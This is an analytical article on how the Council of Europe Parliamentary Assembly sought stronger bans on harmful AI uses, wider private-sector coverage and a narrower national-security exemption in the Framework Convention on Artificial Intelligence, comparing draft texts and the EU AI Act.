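# The Council of Europe Parliamentary Assembly and bans in the AI treaty

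## The Assembly, the treaty procedure and its earlier texts on AI

The first international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe drew up to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Negotiators finished the draft in March 2024. On 18 April, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) gave its view of the draft in Opinion 303, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Assembly welcomed the draft and proposed eleven amendments, including a stronger duty on states to provide for bans on some uses of AI and a narrower exemption for national security. The Council of Europe's foreign ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May with none of the eleven amendments in its operative articles.

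By then the Assembly had been adopting texts on AI for seven years. It had asked for a binding treaty before the governments decided to negotiate one, but it had seldom asked for bans.

### Who decides on a Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. It works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and includes the European Court of Human Rights. It is separate from the European Union, though its members include all 27 EU states as well as non-EU states such as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. The EU took part in the AI negotiations in its own right, alongside the member states, as did non-European states such as the United States, Japan and Canada. The Council of Europe draws up treaties, and each state decides whether to ratify them. Unlike the EU, it cannot legislate for its members.

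The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, adopts those treaties. Between ministerial sessions, the states' ambassadors in Strasbourg, known as the Ministers' Deputies, act for the ministers. The Assembly consists of members of the national parliaments, who meet in Strasbourg for a few part-sessions a year. It states its own position in resolutions, sends recommendations to the Committee of Ministers, which replies to them, and comments on draft treaties in opinions.

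The Assembly must give that opinion before the Committee of Ministers adopts a treaty, as PACE explained when it announced the vote of April 2024. Agence Europe, in *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*, likewise called the vote indispensable to the procedure. The ministers must wait for the opinion but need not follow it. Under the organisation's founding Statute, the Assembly debates and addresses its conclusions to the ministers, who are responsible for concluding treaties. The amendments in Opinion 303 are legally requests, although they are worded like amendments to a bill, with instructions to "replace" one article and "delete" another.

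The ministers also left little room to reconsider the draft. The Council of Europe's announcement that the draft had gone to the Assembly, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence*, already gave the date when the ministers would adopt the treaty.

### A forerunner from 2017

In 2017 the Assembly adopted Recommendation 2102, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*. Yet the list of its earlier work on AI in Opinion 303 starts in 2020. So does the fuller account in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by the Assembly's rapporteur (the member who drafts a committee's report), the Icelandic parliamentarian Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir.

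Its subject was the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, including AI. The Assembly proposed guidelines rather than a treaty. It said that a human being should be responsible for an act whatever the circumstances, so that owners and makers could not excuse themselves by saying the machine had decided. Every machine should stay under human control, and people should be able to take back any power they had given it. Elderly and disabled people should be able to choose a human carer instead of a robot.

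The Assembly went further in one paragraph, repeating a call from a 2015 resolution on drones for states to refrain from any automated selection of people for targeted killing on the basis of mass surveillance data. It extended the call to other AI combat equipment and to software that might damage property or interfere with privacy. Read literally, the last extension covers a lot of ordinary software, and the Assembly did not repeat it in 2020.

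Recommendation 2102 contains an early request that states abstain from a use of AI altogether, but it did not start the campaign for a treaty. In its reply, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), the Committee of Ministers broadly agreed with the recommendation and pointed to work already under way on bioethics and data protection, but did not mention automated targeting.

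### The seven reports of October 2020

The treaty campaign began on 22 October 2020, when the Assembly's Standing Committee, which acts for the Assembly between sessions, adopted texts based on seven reports. The reports covered democratic governance, policing, discrimination, brain-computer interfaces, work, vehicles and health care. Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for international convention* says the committee met by videoconference and puts the number of reports at five, but the adopted texts refer to seven.

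A common appendix to the reports elaborates five principles:

- transparency, including accessibility and explicability (people should be able to get an explanation of how a system works);
- justice and fairness, including non-discrimination;
- human responsibility for decisions, including liability and remedies;
- safety and security;
- privacy and data protection.

Many companies had published similar lists of principles by 2020, but the Assembly objected to leaving them voluntary. In Resolution 2341, *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), it called self-regulation by private actors inadequate because it does not necessarily lead to democratic oversight. It asked instead for a legally binding instrument, backed by an independent body competent to follow the technology and judge its risks. The instrument was meant to "prevent and/or limit" the misuse of AI to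 disrupt democracy, for example by manipulating voters, and to limit the risks when states and private actors use AI to control people. The Assembly identified the concentration of data and power in a few large companies as a separate threat and wanted those companies under democratic oversight. It warned that mass surveillance and automated censorship could lead to "digital authoritarianism", but did not ask for a ban on either.

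The Assembly showed the same restraint in its resolution on policing, Resolution 2342, *Justice by algorithm* (2020), even though it named facial recognition and predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it), which campaigners would later want outlawed. It objected that companies may use intellectual property rights to withhold their source code. It also objected that historical data carry old discrimination into new decisions, where the apparent objectivity of a machine hides it, and that officers and judges short of time may simply do what the system recommends.

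The Assembly proposed only regulatory remedies. States should keep a register of every AI application in the public sector and make sure that each has a sufficient basis in law. They should assess its effects on human rights before it goes into use and periodically afterwards, consult the public, and allow effective judicial review. The Assembly also wanted the police to use only systems that can be scrutinised and tested from within the place of operation. That condition would exclude some products for their opacity rather than their purpose.

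In Resolution 2343, *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* (2020), the Assembly asked states to revise their equality laws to cover AI and to spare victims a disproportionate burden of proof. It also wanted governments to notify parliament before public authorities deploy such systems. In Resolution 2346, *Legal aspects of "autonomous" vehicles* (2020), the Assembly was concerned about a "responsibility gap", because the person in the car may not be liable when software is driving, and criminal law has no way of dealing with the software. It mentioned strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove fault, as one possible answer for civil claims. Neither resolution contains a ban.

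The texts on work and health care are a little tougher, because both call for authorisation before use. In Resolution 2345, *Artificial intelligence and labour markets* (2020), the Assembly said that recruitment systems and others affecting workers' rights should always count as "high risk", with heavier legal requirements. It also said that states should authorise an algorithm for public bodies, such as employment services, only if it is mature and respects human rights. In Recommendation 2185, *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020), it called for independent screening and an exhaustive authorisation process for medical applications, in line with the precautionary principle. It added that trained health professionals should always validate decisions made with the help of AI. An authorisation rule is closer to a ban than a register is, since a system without permission cannot be used,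 but it excludes individual systems rather than a whole type of use.

Only one of the seven texts calls for an outright prohibition. Resolution 2344, *The brain-computer interface* (2020), covers devices that record or stimulate neural activity and connect it to a computer. The Assembly said that developers should pursue this technology only for purposes consistent with human rights and dignity, and added, "Research aimed at incompatible purposes should be prohibited." The prohibition covers research, not deployment, and the Assembly did not list the forbidden purposes. It asked states to define the limits of research and use by law, and to consider new "neurorights" such as mental privacy.

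In 2020 the Assembly asked for regulation and included only one sentence on prohibition. That sentence sets a test, incompatibility with human rights, and leaves others to decide what fails it. The amendment on bans that the Assembly proposed in 2024 uses the same test.

### Autonomous weapons

The Assembly came closest to a red line, a prohibition that names the forbidden use or defines it by fixed criteria, in Resolution 2485, *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*. It adopted the resolution on 27 January 2023 after a plenary debate. These weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. The Assembly argued mainly that only a human being can weigh civilian deaths against military advantage to judge whether an attack is proportionate, so at least a minimum of human control is indispensable.

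It then backed a two-tier approach that a group of European states had proposed in the talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under this approach, weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command are unlawful. Other weapons with some autonomy are allowed but regulated, with human control and responsibility throughout their life cycle.

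The proposal's first tier is a modest ban, under which states would recognise that weapons that cannot be used in line with international law are already "de facto banned". Ævarsdóttir accordingly wrote that they should "remain" banned. The Assembly mentioned a campaign by 54 non-governmental organisations to prohibit research on such weapons as well, but did not join it. It preferred to settle the matter in the UN talks, with the Council of Europe as a fallback if they failed, so it was not asking for any of this to go into the AI treaty.

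### From the recommendation to the vote

The Assembly set out what it wanted from the treaty in Recommendation 2181, *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), the companion to Resolution 2341. It recommended that the Committee of Ministers support a legally binding instrument, possibly a convention. The instrument should take a comprehensive approach, cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, include mechanisms to ensure its implementation and be "addressed to all stakeholders". Read with Resolution 2341, the last phrase clearly includes private companies. In the health care text, the Assembly added that states outside the Council of Europe should be able to join.

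The Committee of Ministers replied on 7 July 2021, in *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2021), largely by quoting decisions the ministers had taken in Hamburg that May. The ministers had given priority to a legal framework for AI that would protect human rights and be "conducive to innovation". The Deputies were to focus on a possible binding instrument "of a transversal character", meaning one that applies across sectors and contains general common principles. Further instruments, binding or not, could deal with particular sectors. Negotiations on the transversal instrument were to start by May 2022.

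The Assembly was getting what it wanted on the main point, although the ministers still spoke of a "possible" framework. They made no commitment on "all stakeholders". In their reply they mentioned business operators among those who use AI, but did not say whether the treaty would cover them. Ævarsdóttir later read "transversal" as a mandate to include the private sector, but the governments settled on something looser.

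The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) examined whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), negotiated the text. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* and *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI* trace the committees' meetings, and the Assembly's documents supply the rest of the chronology.

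| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | CAHAI comes into being |
| October 2020 | The Assembly calls for a binding treaty |
| July 2021 | The Committee of Ministers replies |
| December 2021 | CAHAI finishes with a paper on possible elements of a legal framework |
| April 2022 | CAI holds the first of its ten meetings |
| February 2023 | CAI decides to publish a "Zero Draft"; further drafts follow in July and December |
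| 15 March 2024 | CAI submits the finished draft to the Committee of Ministers |
| 20 March 2024 | The Committee of Ministers sends it to the Assembly |
| 16 April 2024 | Date of the report by the Assembly's Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights |
| 18 April 2024 | The Assembly adopts Opinion 303 |

The Assembly already knew the draft when it arrived, because it could send representatives to CAI, though without a vote. Ævarsdóttir, who had chaired its Sub-Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights in 2022 and 2023, attended several plenary meetings, sent in written comments and proposed wording. But she could not join the drafting group, which met before each plenary and admitted only potential Parties, meaning the EU and the states that might later join the treaty. By her account, that group settled some of the final compromises, above all on the treaty's scope, so late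 that the plenary had no time for meaningful analysis or debate.

She was a participant who had lost the argument on scope, which may have influenced her account. But her report quotes Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director responsible for this field, who was also unhappy that the negotiations had moved away from the multistakeholder model first envisaged.

The Assembly's stage was just as hurried. The legal affairs committee appointed Ævarsdóttir rapporteur on 4 March, before the draft was final. The ministers' formal request, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), is dated 9 April. The committee officially received the file on 15 April, and its report is dated 16 April. To answer within the April part-session, as it had promised, the Assembly had to use its urgent procedure. The president opened the sitting at 15:36 on 18 April and gave Ævarsdóttir the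 floor, according to the official record, PACE's *Debate under urgent procedure* (2024).

The Assembly's voting record for the *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) shows 66 votes in favour, none against and no abstentions. The Assembly has 306 seats, so the vote was unanimous among a small number of members. Digital Watch dates the opinion to 16 April, which is the date of the committee's report. Agence Europe gives the correct date but wrote that the Assembly "unanimously approved the draft" convention, when members had approved an opinion on the draft with eleven proposals for changing it.

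## The Assembly's case for a stronger duty to ban

The eighth of the eleven amendments concerned Article 16.4, the treaty's only clause on bans. The draft of 15 March 2024 required each Party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for certain uses of AI if it considered them incompatible with human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law. (A moratorium is a temporary ban.) In paragraph 9.8 of Opinion 303, the Assembly proposed that each Party instead take the legislative or other measures needed to "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium, a ban or limitations" where such uses "are considered incompatible" with the same values.

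The draft requires a government to consider a ban, while the Assembly's version requires it to have the legal means to impose one. The Assembly also removed the wording that leaves each Party to judge its own uses of AI, but did not give that role to anyone else.

The draft clause requires a government to consider acting against a use of AI only after deciding that the use is incompatible with human rights. A government that has formed no view therefore has nothing to assess. This order is odd, because one would expect a government to examine a doubtful use before deciding whether it is compatible. The Council of Europe's press announcement of May 2024, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy reproduces in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), describes a more sensible rule, under which Parties assess the need for a ban where the risks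 "may be incompatible" with human rights standards, but the article does not include the word "may".

However, Article 4 of the same draft obliges each Party to have measures ensuring that AI activities are consistent with its human rights obligations. A government that finds a clear violation must therefore end it, whatever Article 16.4 requires. The dispute over the ban clause matters more where a violation is debatable, and where the threat is to democracy, because there the draft only requires measures that "seek to ensure" protection.

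### From a list of banned practices to a duty to assess

Ævarsdóttir correctly described her wording as similar to earlier versions of the draft. Those versions also show how far the text had already moved away from red lines.

CAHAI, the committee that did the preparatory work for the negotiations, used the term "red lines" in its final paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), but did not set any. It recommended that the treaty allow for full or partial bans on AI systems that present an unacceptable risk. It singled out two kinds of system for "particular attention". The first uses biometrics (measurements of the face, voice or body) to identify people, sort them into categories or infer their emotions, especially where this leads to mass surveillance. The second uses social scoring to determine access to essential services.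 CAHAI allowed for "possible legitimate exceptions" even for these systems. It wanted bans only where no other feasible and equally efficient measure would reduce the risk, and it wanted a procedure for lifting them.

The chair of CAI turned those examples into draft prohibitions. Article 14 of the chair's *Zero Draft* (2022), a restricted document dated 30 June, would have banned public authorities from using biometric AI to identify people, categorise them or infer their emotions. It would also have banned social scoring that leads to disproportionate or unrelated disadvantage. The biometric ban had no exceptions, so read literally it would have covered a computerised fingerprint search after a burglary as well as cameras that scan a crowd. This may be one reason it did not last.

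The *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), dated 6 January 2023, no longer included the list. It only required states to provide for the possibility of a ban where the "competent domestic authority" thought one appropriate and necessary.

The wording that the Assembly later revived appeared in July in the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), under which each Party was to "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures". The chair had marked the whole article with an asterisk to show that the committee had not yet discussed it. The December 2023 draft, which records the outcome of the second reading, still has the sentence in square brackets, which usually mark treaty text that negotiators have yet to agree. The Assembly was asking the governments to return to a sentence they had not agreed on in the eight months since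 it appeared.

| Text | What a Party would have to do | Who judges the use | Uses named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAHAI paper, December 2021 | Provide for the possibility of a moratorium or ban | A risk classification with objective criteria | Two kinds, for attention only |
| Zero Draft, June 2022 | Ban the listed practices and provide for the possibility of banning others | The treaty for the list, a common risk method for the rest | Biometrics by public authorities; social scoring |
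| Revised Zero Draft, January 2023 | Provide for the possibility of a moratorium or ban | The competent domestic authority | None |
| Drafts of July and December 2023 | Put in place mechanisms for a moratorium, ban or other appropriate measures | Not stated | None |
| Final draft, March 2024 | Assess the need for a moratorium, ban or other appropriate measures | Each Party | None |
| Assembly's amendment, April 2024 | Put in place mechanisms for a moratorium, ban or limitations | Not stated | None |

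The Assembly tightened the 2023 sentence in two places. It replaced "other appropriate measures" with "limitations", which rules out responding with a training course or a guidance note. It also changed "and" to "or" in the 2023 drafts' reference to uses incompatible with human rights, democracy "and" the rule of law, so that a conflict with any one of them is enough.

### The rapporteur's argument and the text of her amendment

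Ævarsdóttir objected that the draft treaty left the Parties too much leeway, because they only had to assess the need for a ban and each decided for itself which uses were incompatible. For the second point, she relied on the draft Explanatory Report, the treaty's official commentary, which the Assembly received with the treaty text. In it, the Council of Europe stated that each Party decides whether a use is incompatible and whether to respond with a ban or a milder measure. Ævarsdóttir added that the commentary contained no objective criteria and no examples of prohibited uses.

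She was right about that. The commentary contains guidance on procedure, most of which comes from CAHAI's last-resort test. Under that test, a state should consider a ban only for an unacceptable risk, look first for ways to mitigate it, consult the public, and provide for a review that could reverse the ban. This guidance helps a government avoid banning too much, but it doesn't help anyone show that a government has banned too little.

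Her amendment names no use and contains no criteria either, so it leaves open the gap she described. It also accepts "limitations" in place of a ban, and these could range from a near-total prohibition to a minor restriction.

Because the amendment refers to "mechanisms", a state could comply with its literal wording by passing a law that allows some authority to ban a use of AI, even if the authority never bans one. Ævarsdóttir evidently meant more. In her memorandum, she paraphrases the amendment as a duty to put in place "a moratorium or ban or limitations", omitting the words "mechanisms for", and infers that states should prohibit, suspend or appropriately limit every use found incompatible. If the Assembly wanted that result, it would have been safer to write it into the clause.

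In her memorandum, Ævarsdóttir says that the phrase "are considered incompatible" refers to a decision that either the Conference of the Parties or a country's own authorities may take, and that they may rely on other legal instruments in taking it. This reading could give the amendment some force. The Conference can make only non-binding recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty, but if its finding of incompatibility triggered a duty to act, a recommendation would have a binding consequence. However, the amendment itself does not specify who decides. The Assembly also did not ask the governments to change the passage in the Explanatory Report that leaves the decision to each Party, although another of its amendments offered a change to that report as an alternative. The Council of Europe kept the passage almost word for word in the final version, so a reluctant government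 could have accepted the Assembly's clause and still cited that passage against it.

Ævarsdóttir hoped that CAI would draw up further instruments, binding or not, to supply the list of prohibited uses that the draft lacked. The Conference of the Parties could give examples of such uses, and the national bodies that oversee the treaty could propose lists or comment on them. She had limited her own amendments to those that seemed reasonable given the draft's structure and purpose. When a general treaty leaves the detail to later instruments, a list of prohibited uses naturally belongs in those instruments.

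### What others wanted

Ævarsdóttir's report records that several bodies had asked for stronger provisions on bans in the weeks before the vote. On 11 March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, regretted the absence of red lines that would prohibit AI applications "from the outset". It found neither clear criteria nor specific examples in the drafts. On 13 March the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights called it essential for the treaty to set clear criteria for identifying and banning unacceptable risks in all the states that join. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer in the negotiations, protested on 14 March at the lack of "clear and unambiguous criteria for bans".

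Amnesty International made the strongest demand, asking in a submission of 11 April for red lines against practices incompatible with human rights, including public facial recognition and predictive policing.

The Commissioner and the network wanted common criteria, which someone would still have to apply. Amnesty wanted the bans named in the treaty itself. The Assembly adopted neither proposal and had little in common with these critics beyond their complaint. Bans were also not the main concern of every group that lobbied on the treaty. According to Ævarsdóttir, the joint civil society letter of March 2024 was about private companies and national security, and the Conference of international NGOs sent her proposed amendments, none of which was on bans.

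Some groups have called for a moratorium rather than a permanent ban, according to the freedom of expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2024). Allen & Overy's *UN calls for moratorium on AI systems that pose serious risks* reports that in September 2021 the UN human rights office called on states to suspend remote biometric recognition in public spaces until adequate safeguards exist. Such a moratorium specifies the use to be stopped, which the Assembly's clause does not, but allows the technology to return.

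### A fixed list in a worldwide treaty

The best reason for a list of bans is that, under the draft, the government that judges whether a surveillance system is compatible with human rights is often the one that has just bought it. A list settles the question before anyone has spent money on the system or come to rely on it, and it gives courts and opposition parties a specific provision to cite. It would also give every Party the same rule. The European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the draft's very general provisions would lead states to apply it in divergent ways, and a clause that lets each Party decide for itself makes this almost certain. ARTICLE 19 adds that some uses carry risks too high for a society to take, and that the people who bear them very often belong to already marginalised groups.

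However, a treaty is a poor place for a list that may need changing. The chair's Zero Draft would have required every Party to accept an amendment before it took effect, so a single state could have blocked the removal of an outdated ban or the addition of a new one. A short list could also be read as allowing whatever is missing from it. And with 11 states from outside the Council of Europe taking part in the negotiations, a list that everyone could sign might have been very short, or had so many exceptions that governments could use it to justify the practices it was meant to ban.

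The European Union does have a list of banned AI practices, in Article 5 of the AI Act. The first version, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, disappointed the people who had campaigned for a list. The digital rights network EDRi complained in *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* that it would not ban most biometric mass surveillance. The EU adopted a revised version in 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover, among other things, certain kinds of social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

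It also bans the police from using live remote facial recognition in public places, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious offences. For these uses, the police need a national law that permits them and normally the prior approval of a court or an independent authority.

Article 5 shows that states with different police traditions can agree on named prohibitions. But their agreement took pages of definitions and exceptions, in a regulation that binds 27 states directly under a common court. The Framework Convention has no court of its own, and it had to suit countries such as Japan and the United States. On balance, these differences make a detailed list on the EU model unrealistic for the treaty. They are a weak argument against the common criteria that the Commissioner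 wanted, which would have been shorter and easier to adapt.

### Police cameras in a city square

Suppose a city's police want to put cameras in the main square, compare the face of everyone who crosses it with a watchlist of wanted people, from shoplifters to murder suspects, and stop anyone who matches. The treaty covers ordinary law enforcement as long as national security is not at stake, so Article 16 applies.

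One government regards this use of cameras as lawful policing, so Article 16.4 of the draft imposes no duty on it. Other paragraphs of Article 16 still require it to have measures for assessing, monitoring and documenting the risks. The Assembly's version would also require the government to have some legal way to switch the cameras off, such as a power for the data protection authority to suspend them, but would not require it to use that power.

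Suppose the data protection authority disagrees with the government and finds that scanning every passer-by breaches the right to private life. On Ævarsdóttir's reading of the amendment, the state must then ban, suspend or limit the scanning, even if the interior ministry objects, because a domestic authority has considered the use incompatible. The ministry would reply that the Explanatory Report leaves the finding to the Party, and that national law decides which office speaks for the Party. The amendment could have mattered most in this situation, but its wording does not settle the dispute.

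Another government concludes that the same plan is incompatible with human rights. Under the draft, it must assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or something else. It could comply with Article 16.4 just by putting up warning signs and quickly deleting faces that match nobody, although someone might still challenge the cameras under Article 4 or before a human rights court. Under the Assembly's version, it would need a mechanism that can ban, suspend or limit the system, and on Ævarsdóttir's reading the government would have to use that mechanism. But it could choose only to limit the system, for example by letting the police use the cameras for a few hours at a time, with a judge's permission, to look for one suspect in a serious crime.

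That outcome is close to what Article 5 of the AI Act allows. The difference is that EU law prohibits the watchlist scheme in the form described, whatever either government thinks of it. Under Amnesty's red line, both countries would have to remove the cameras.

### The uses the Assembly named in 2025

On 3 October 2025, eighteen months after the vote on the treaty, the Assembly adopted Resolution 2628, *Artificial intelligence and migration*, based on a report by the Finnish parliamentarian Petri Honkonen. The resolution calls for a ban on specific tools, including automated credibility assessment (software that judges whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth), emotion recognition, and risk profiling based on nationality or ethnicity. It does so on the grounds that the tools lack scientific validity and are incompatible with Articles 3 and 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights,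 which prohibit inhuman treatment and discrimination.

Here the Assembly applies the incompatibility test of 2024 and states which uses fail it. On emotion recognition, it also went further than the AI Act, which bans the practice in workplaces and education but not at borders. The resolution notes that the Act classes migration-related AI as high-risk, and so regulates it. The resolution calls for additional safeguards.

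The Assembly asked for restraint on other technologies, though not always consistently. In one paragraph, it said that predictive policing and biometric identification of people in transit "must be limited to strictly necessary and proportionate use". In the next, it said that states should prohibit "AI-driven mass surveillance, such as drones and facial recognition". Facial recognition is a form of biometric identification, so the two paragraphs are consistent only if the ban covers indiscriminate scanning of everyone on a route and the restraint covers targeted checks. For facial recognition in automated border tunnels, the Assembly asked only for testing for differences between demographic groups. It ruled out using lie detectors to process asylum claims and justifying detention with software that predicts who will abscond. It also called for a ban on sharing biometric data with a migrant's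 country of origin where there is any risk of persecution.

All of these requests concern migrants, refugees and asylum seekers, not the general public, so they would not settle the case of the cameras in the square.

The resolution also overstates what the treaty contains. It says that the Framework Convention "limits biometric categorisation to strictly necessary and proportionate cases", but no article mentions biometric categorisation. The chair's 2022 Zero Draft mentioned it in a list of banned practices, which was gone by January 2023.

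## The Assembly's case for a wider scope

Article 16.4, the clause on bans, applies only to uses of AI within the treaty's scope, which Article 3 defines. Governments do not have to consider banning any other use, and the Assembly's stronger clause would not have changed that. Ævarsdóttir called the restricted scope the most problematic aspect of the draft.

Article 3 applies the whole treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a company that screens benefit claims for a ministry. Other private actors have a looser duty under Article 3.1.b. Article 3.2 exempts national security, Article 3.3 excludes research on systems not yet available for use, and Article 3.4 excludes national defence. The Assembly did not seek to change Article 3.3, although Amnesty International had objected to it. That was reasonable, since the exclusion already leaves out testing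 that could interfere with human rights.

### Private actors

Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, notes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the treaty's Zero Draft of 2022 and the revision of January 2023 expressly covered both public and private actors, but that the July 2023 draft no longer regulated private actors directly.

In the Council of Europe's draft of December 2023, the negotiators still had three options:

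- Option A applied the treaty to all AI activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, whoever carried them out.
- Option B applied it to public authorities and those acting for them. For other private entities, each Party would only "take appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention".
- Option C began with a rule as broad as Option A's, but added a clause under which Parties would address the risks from private entities "progressively".

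Ævarsdóttir supported Option A. Shortly before the final meeting, new options appeared that would have let a state opt out of covering private actors. She could have accepted one of them, which set strict conditions for opting out and still required the state to act on the risks. Under that option, the treaty would have covered companies by default, and a government that wanted to exclude them would have had to do so openly.

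The drafting group settled on a weaker rule. Under Article 3.1.b, each Party must "address risks and impacts" from private actors in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it declares whether it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain the treaty's main duties, including Article 16.4. Neither option is the default, and a Party may switch between them at any time. Ævarsdóttir called this an "à la carte" system.

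In Opinion 303, the Assembly objected that the arrangement was "far from ideal for legal certainty", because nobody could tell from the treaty what a given Party owed. It also called the separate treatment of the private sector a "significant loophole", since private companies develop and run many AI systems. Finally, it thought that Article 3.1.b went against the principle of positive obligations in the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, under which states must protect people from abuses by private actors as well as refrain from abuses themselves.

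The third objection is overstated. Article 3.1.b bars a Party from derogating from its international human rights obligations, so a member state of the Council of Europe has the same duties under the European Convention on Human Rights whatever it declares. The loophole is more serious for countries such as the United States and Japan, which are not subject to the European Court of Human Rights.

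### How much Article 3.1.b requires

The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) states that to address a risk, a Party needs measures to deal with it and cannot merely acknowledge it. These measures need not include new legislation and may be voluntary, so a government could rely at least partly on an industry code of conduct.

Stoyanova doubts that the choice between the two options makes much difference. The second seems to give states more discretion, but she finds it hard to distinguish from the first because the guidance on suitable measures covers Article 3.1.b as a whole. In her view, the treaty can be read as imposing positive obligations on states to regulate private actors, much as the European Convention on Human Rights does, and these obligations include preventing harm.

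Another passage of the Explanatory Report supports her, because it makes full application less demanding than it sounds. The Council of Europe allows Parties to meet even the treaty's full duties through administrative measures, non-binding guidance or industry agreements that help companies regulate themselves.

The choice still matters to anyone who wants to hold a government to account. A Party that applies Chapters II to VI to companies must have measures on each subject listed there, such as a way for people to complain to a competent authority. Its duty under Article 16.4 also extends to companies' uses of AI. A Party that takes "other appropriate measures" has no such list to follow, so a critic would have to make the much vaguer argument that its measures, taken together, fail to address the risks.

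Despite her objections, Ævarsdóttir proposed no amendment on private actors. The compromise had been so difficult that she thought it "rather unrealistic" to expect all the negotiators to reopen it. The Assembly instead called on its member states to declare, when they ratified, that they would apply the treaty fully to private actors. It asked the Conference of the Parties to review how every Party complied with Article 3.1.b, and hoped that peer pressure would gradually persuade the countries that chose otherwise. Article 24 helps because it requires every Party to report on what it does about private actors, whichever option it picks.

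The call was a sensible tactic because any member state could follow it without needing agreement from the United States or Japan. But the Assembly could not enforce the call and asked nothing comparable of the non-member states, where the loophole was widest.

### National security

Ævarsdóttir was less willing to compromise on national security. She wrote that she "cannot accept a full exemption", and the first of the opinion's eleven amendments (paragraph 9.1) would have replaced Article 3.2. That amendment was hardly more realistic than one on private actors, since she herself described scope as the most disputed subject of the negotiations.

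The December 2023 draft contained a separate set of options on national security, also labelled with letters. Ævarsdóttir based her wording partly on the last, Option C. The table compares the main versions.

| Text | What a Party may do | For which AI activities | Respect for international law |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, security Option A | Not apply the treaty | Those protecting "essential" national security interests | A condition ("if") |
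| December 2023, security Option B | Take the measures it "determines are necessary" | Those protecting national security interests | The measures must be consistent with it |
| December 2023, security Option C | Restrict the application of provisions | Those "necessary" to protect essential national security interests | A condition ("if") |
| March 2024 draft and adopted treaty | Not apply the treaty | Those "related to the protection of" national security interests | An understanding ("with the understanding that") |
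| Assembly's amendment | Restrict the application of provisions | Those "necessary" to protect national security or national defence interests | A condition ("if") |

The final text is looser than even the first option of December 2023. It drops the word "essential" and requires only that an activity be "related to" protecting national security. The exemption also depends on an activity's purpose, not on who carries it out. According to the Explanatory Report, it applies "regardless of the type of entities", so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence service.

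Under the Assembly's version, the treaty would apply to national security unless a government had grounds for restricting its application. The government would have to show that the AI activity was necessary, not just connected with national security. Unlike security Option B, the amendment does not let the government decide for itself what is necessary.

However, the amendment's wording is flawed because it applies the necessity test to the AI activity, not to the restriction of the treaty. A surveillance system may well be necessary to catch a spy, even if a duty to test it and document its risks would not hinder the search. Read literally, the amendment would still allow a government to drop that duty. Ævarsdóttir suggested that the Explanatory Report could set out the usual human rights test of legality, necessity and proportionality, which would have helped. She also removed the word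 "essential" from the option she had borrowed, which made a restriction slightly easier to justify.

Ævarsdóttir argued mainly that human rights law already deals with national security without exempting it. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may interfere with privacy to protect national security, but the interference must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, also applies to data processing for national security, with exceptions and restrictions. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, similarly allows restrictions on national security grounds. Ævarsdóttir concluded that a blanket exemption was "completely unjustified". The Conference of international NGOs added that the AI treaty creates no new rights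 and only adapts existing ones to AI, so it saw no justification for a national security loophole in this treaty alone.

The obvious reply is that Article 3.2 already presupposes compliance with those treaties. Under the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the rights and, where the relevant treaties so require, be necessary and proportionate. Someone unlawfully watched by a European intelligence service can still bring a case under the European Convention on Human Rights. An exemption from the AI treaty also wouldn't reduce anyone's rights if the treaty creates no new ones.

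The exemption does remove procedural duties, including those to assess and document risks, provide for independent oversight and consider a ban. These duties matter a great deal in secret surveillance, where the people affected often don't know they have anything to complain about. Ævarsdóttir also pointed out that, unlike the arrangement for the private sector, the security exemption carries no reporting duty. The adopted Article 24, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), confirms that Parties must report on what they do under Article 3.1.a and b, but not under Article 3.2. A government can therefore rely on the "understanding" that its intelligence services respect human rights without ever explaining to the other Parties how it ensures this. This is the best reason for the Assembly's amendment, and pointing to existing human rights law does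 not answer it.

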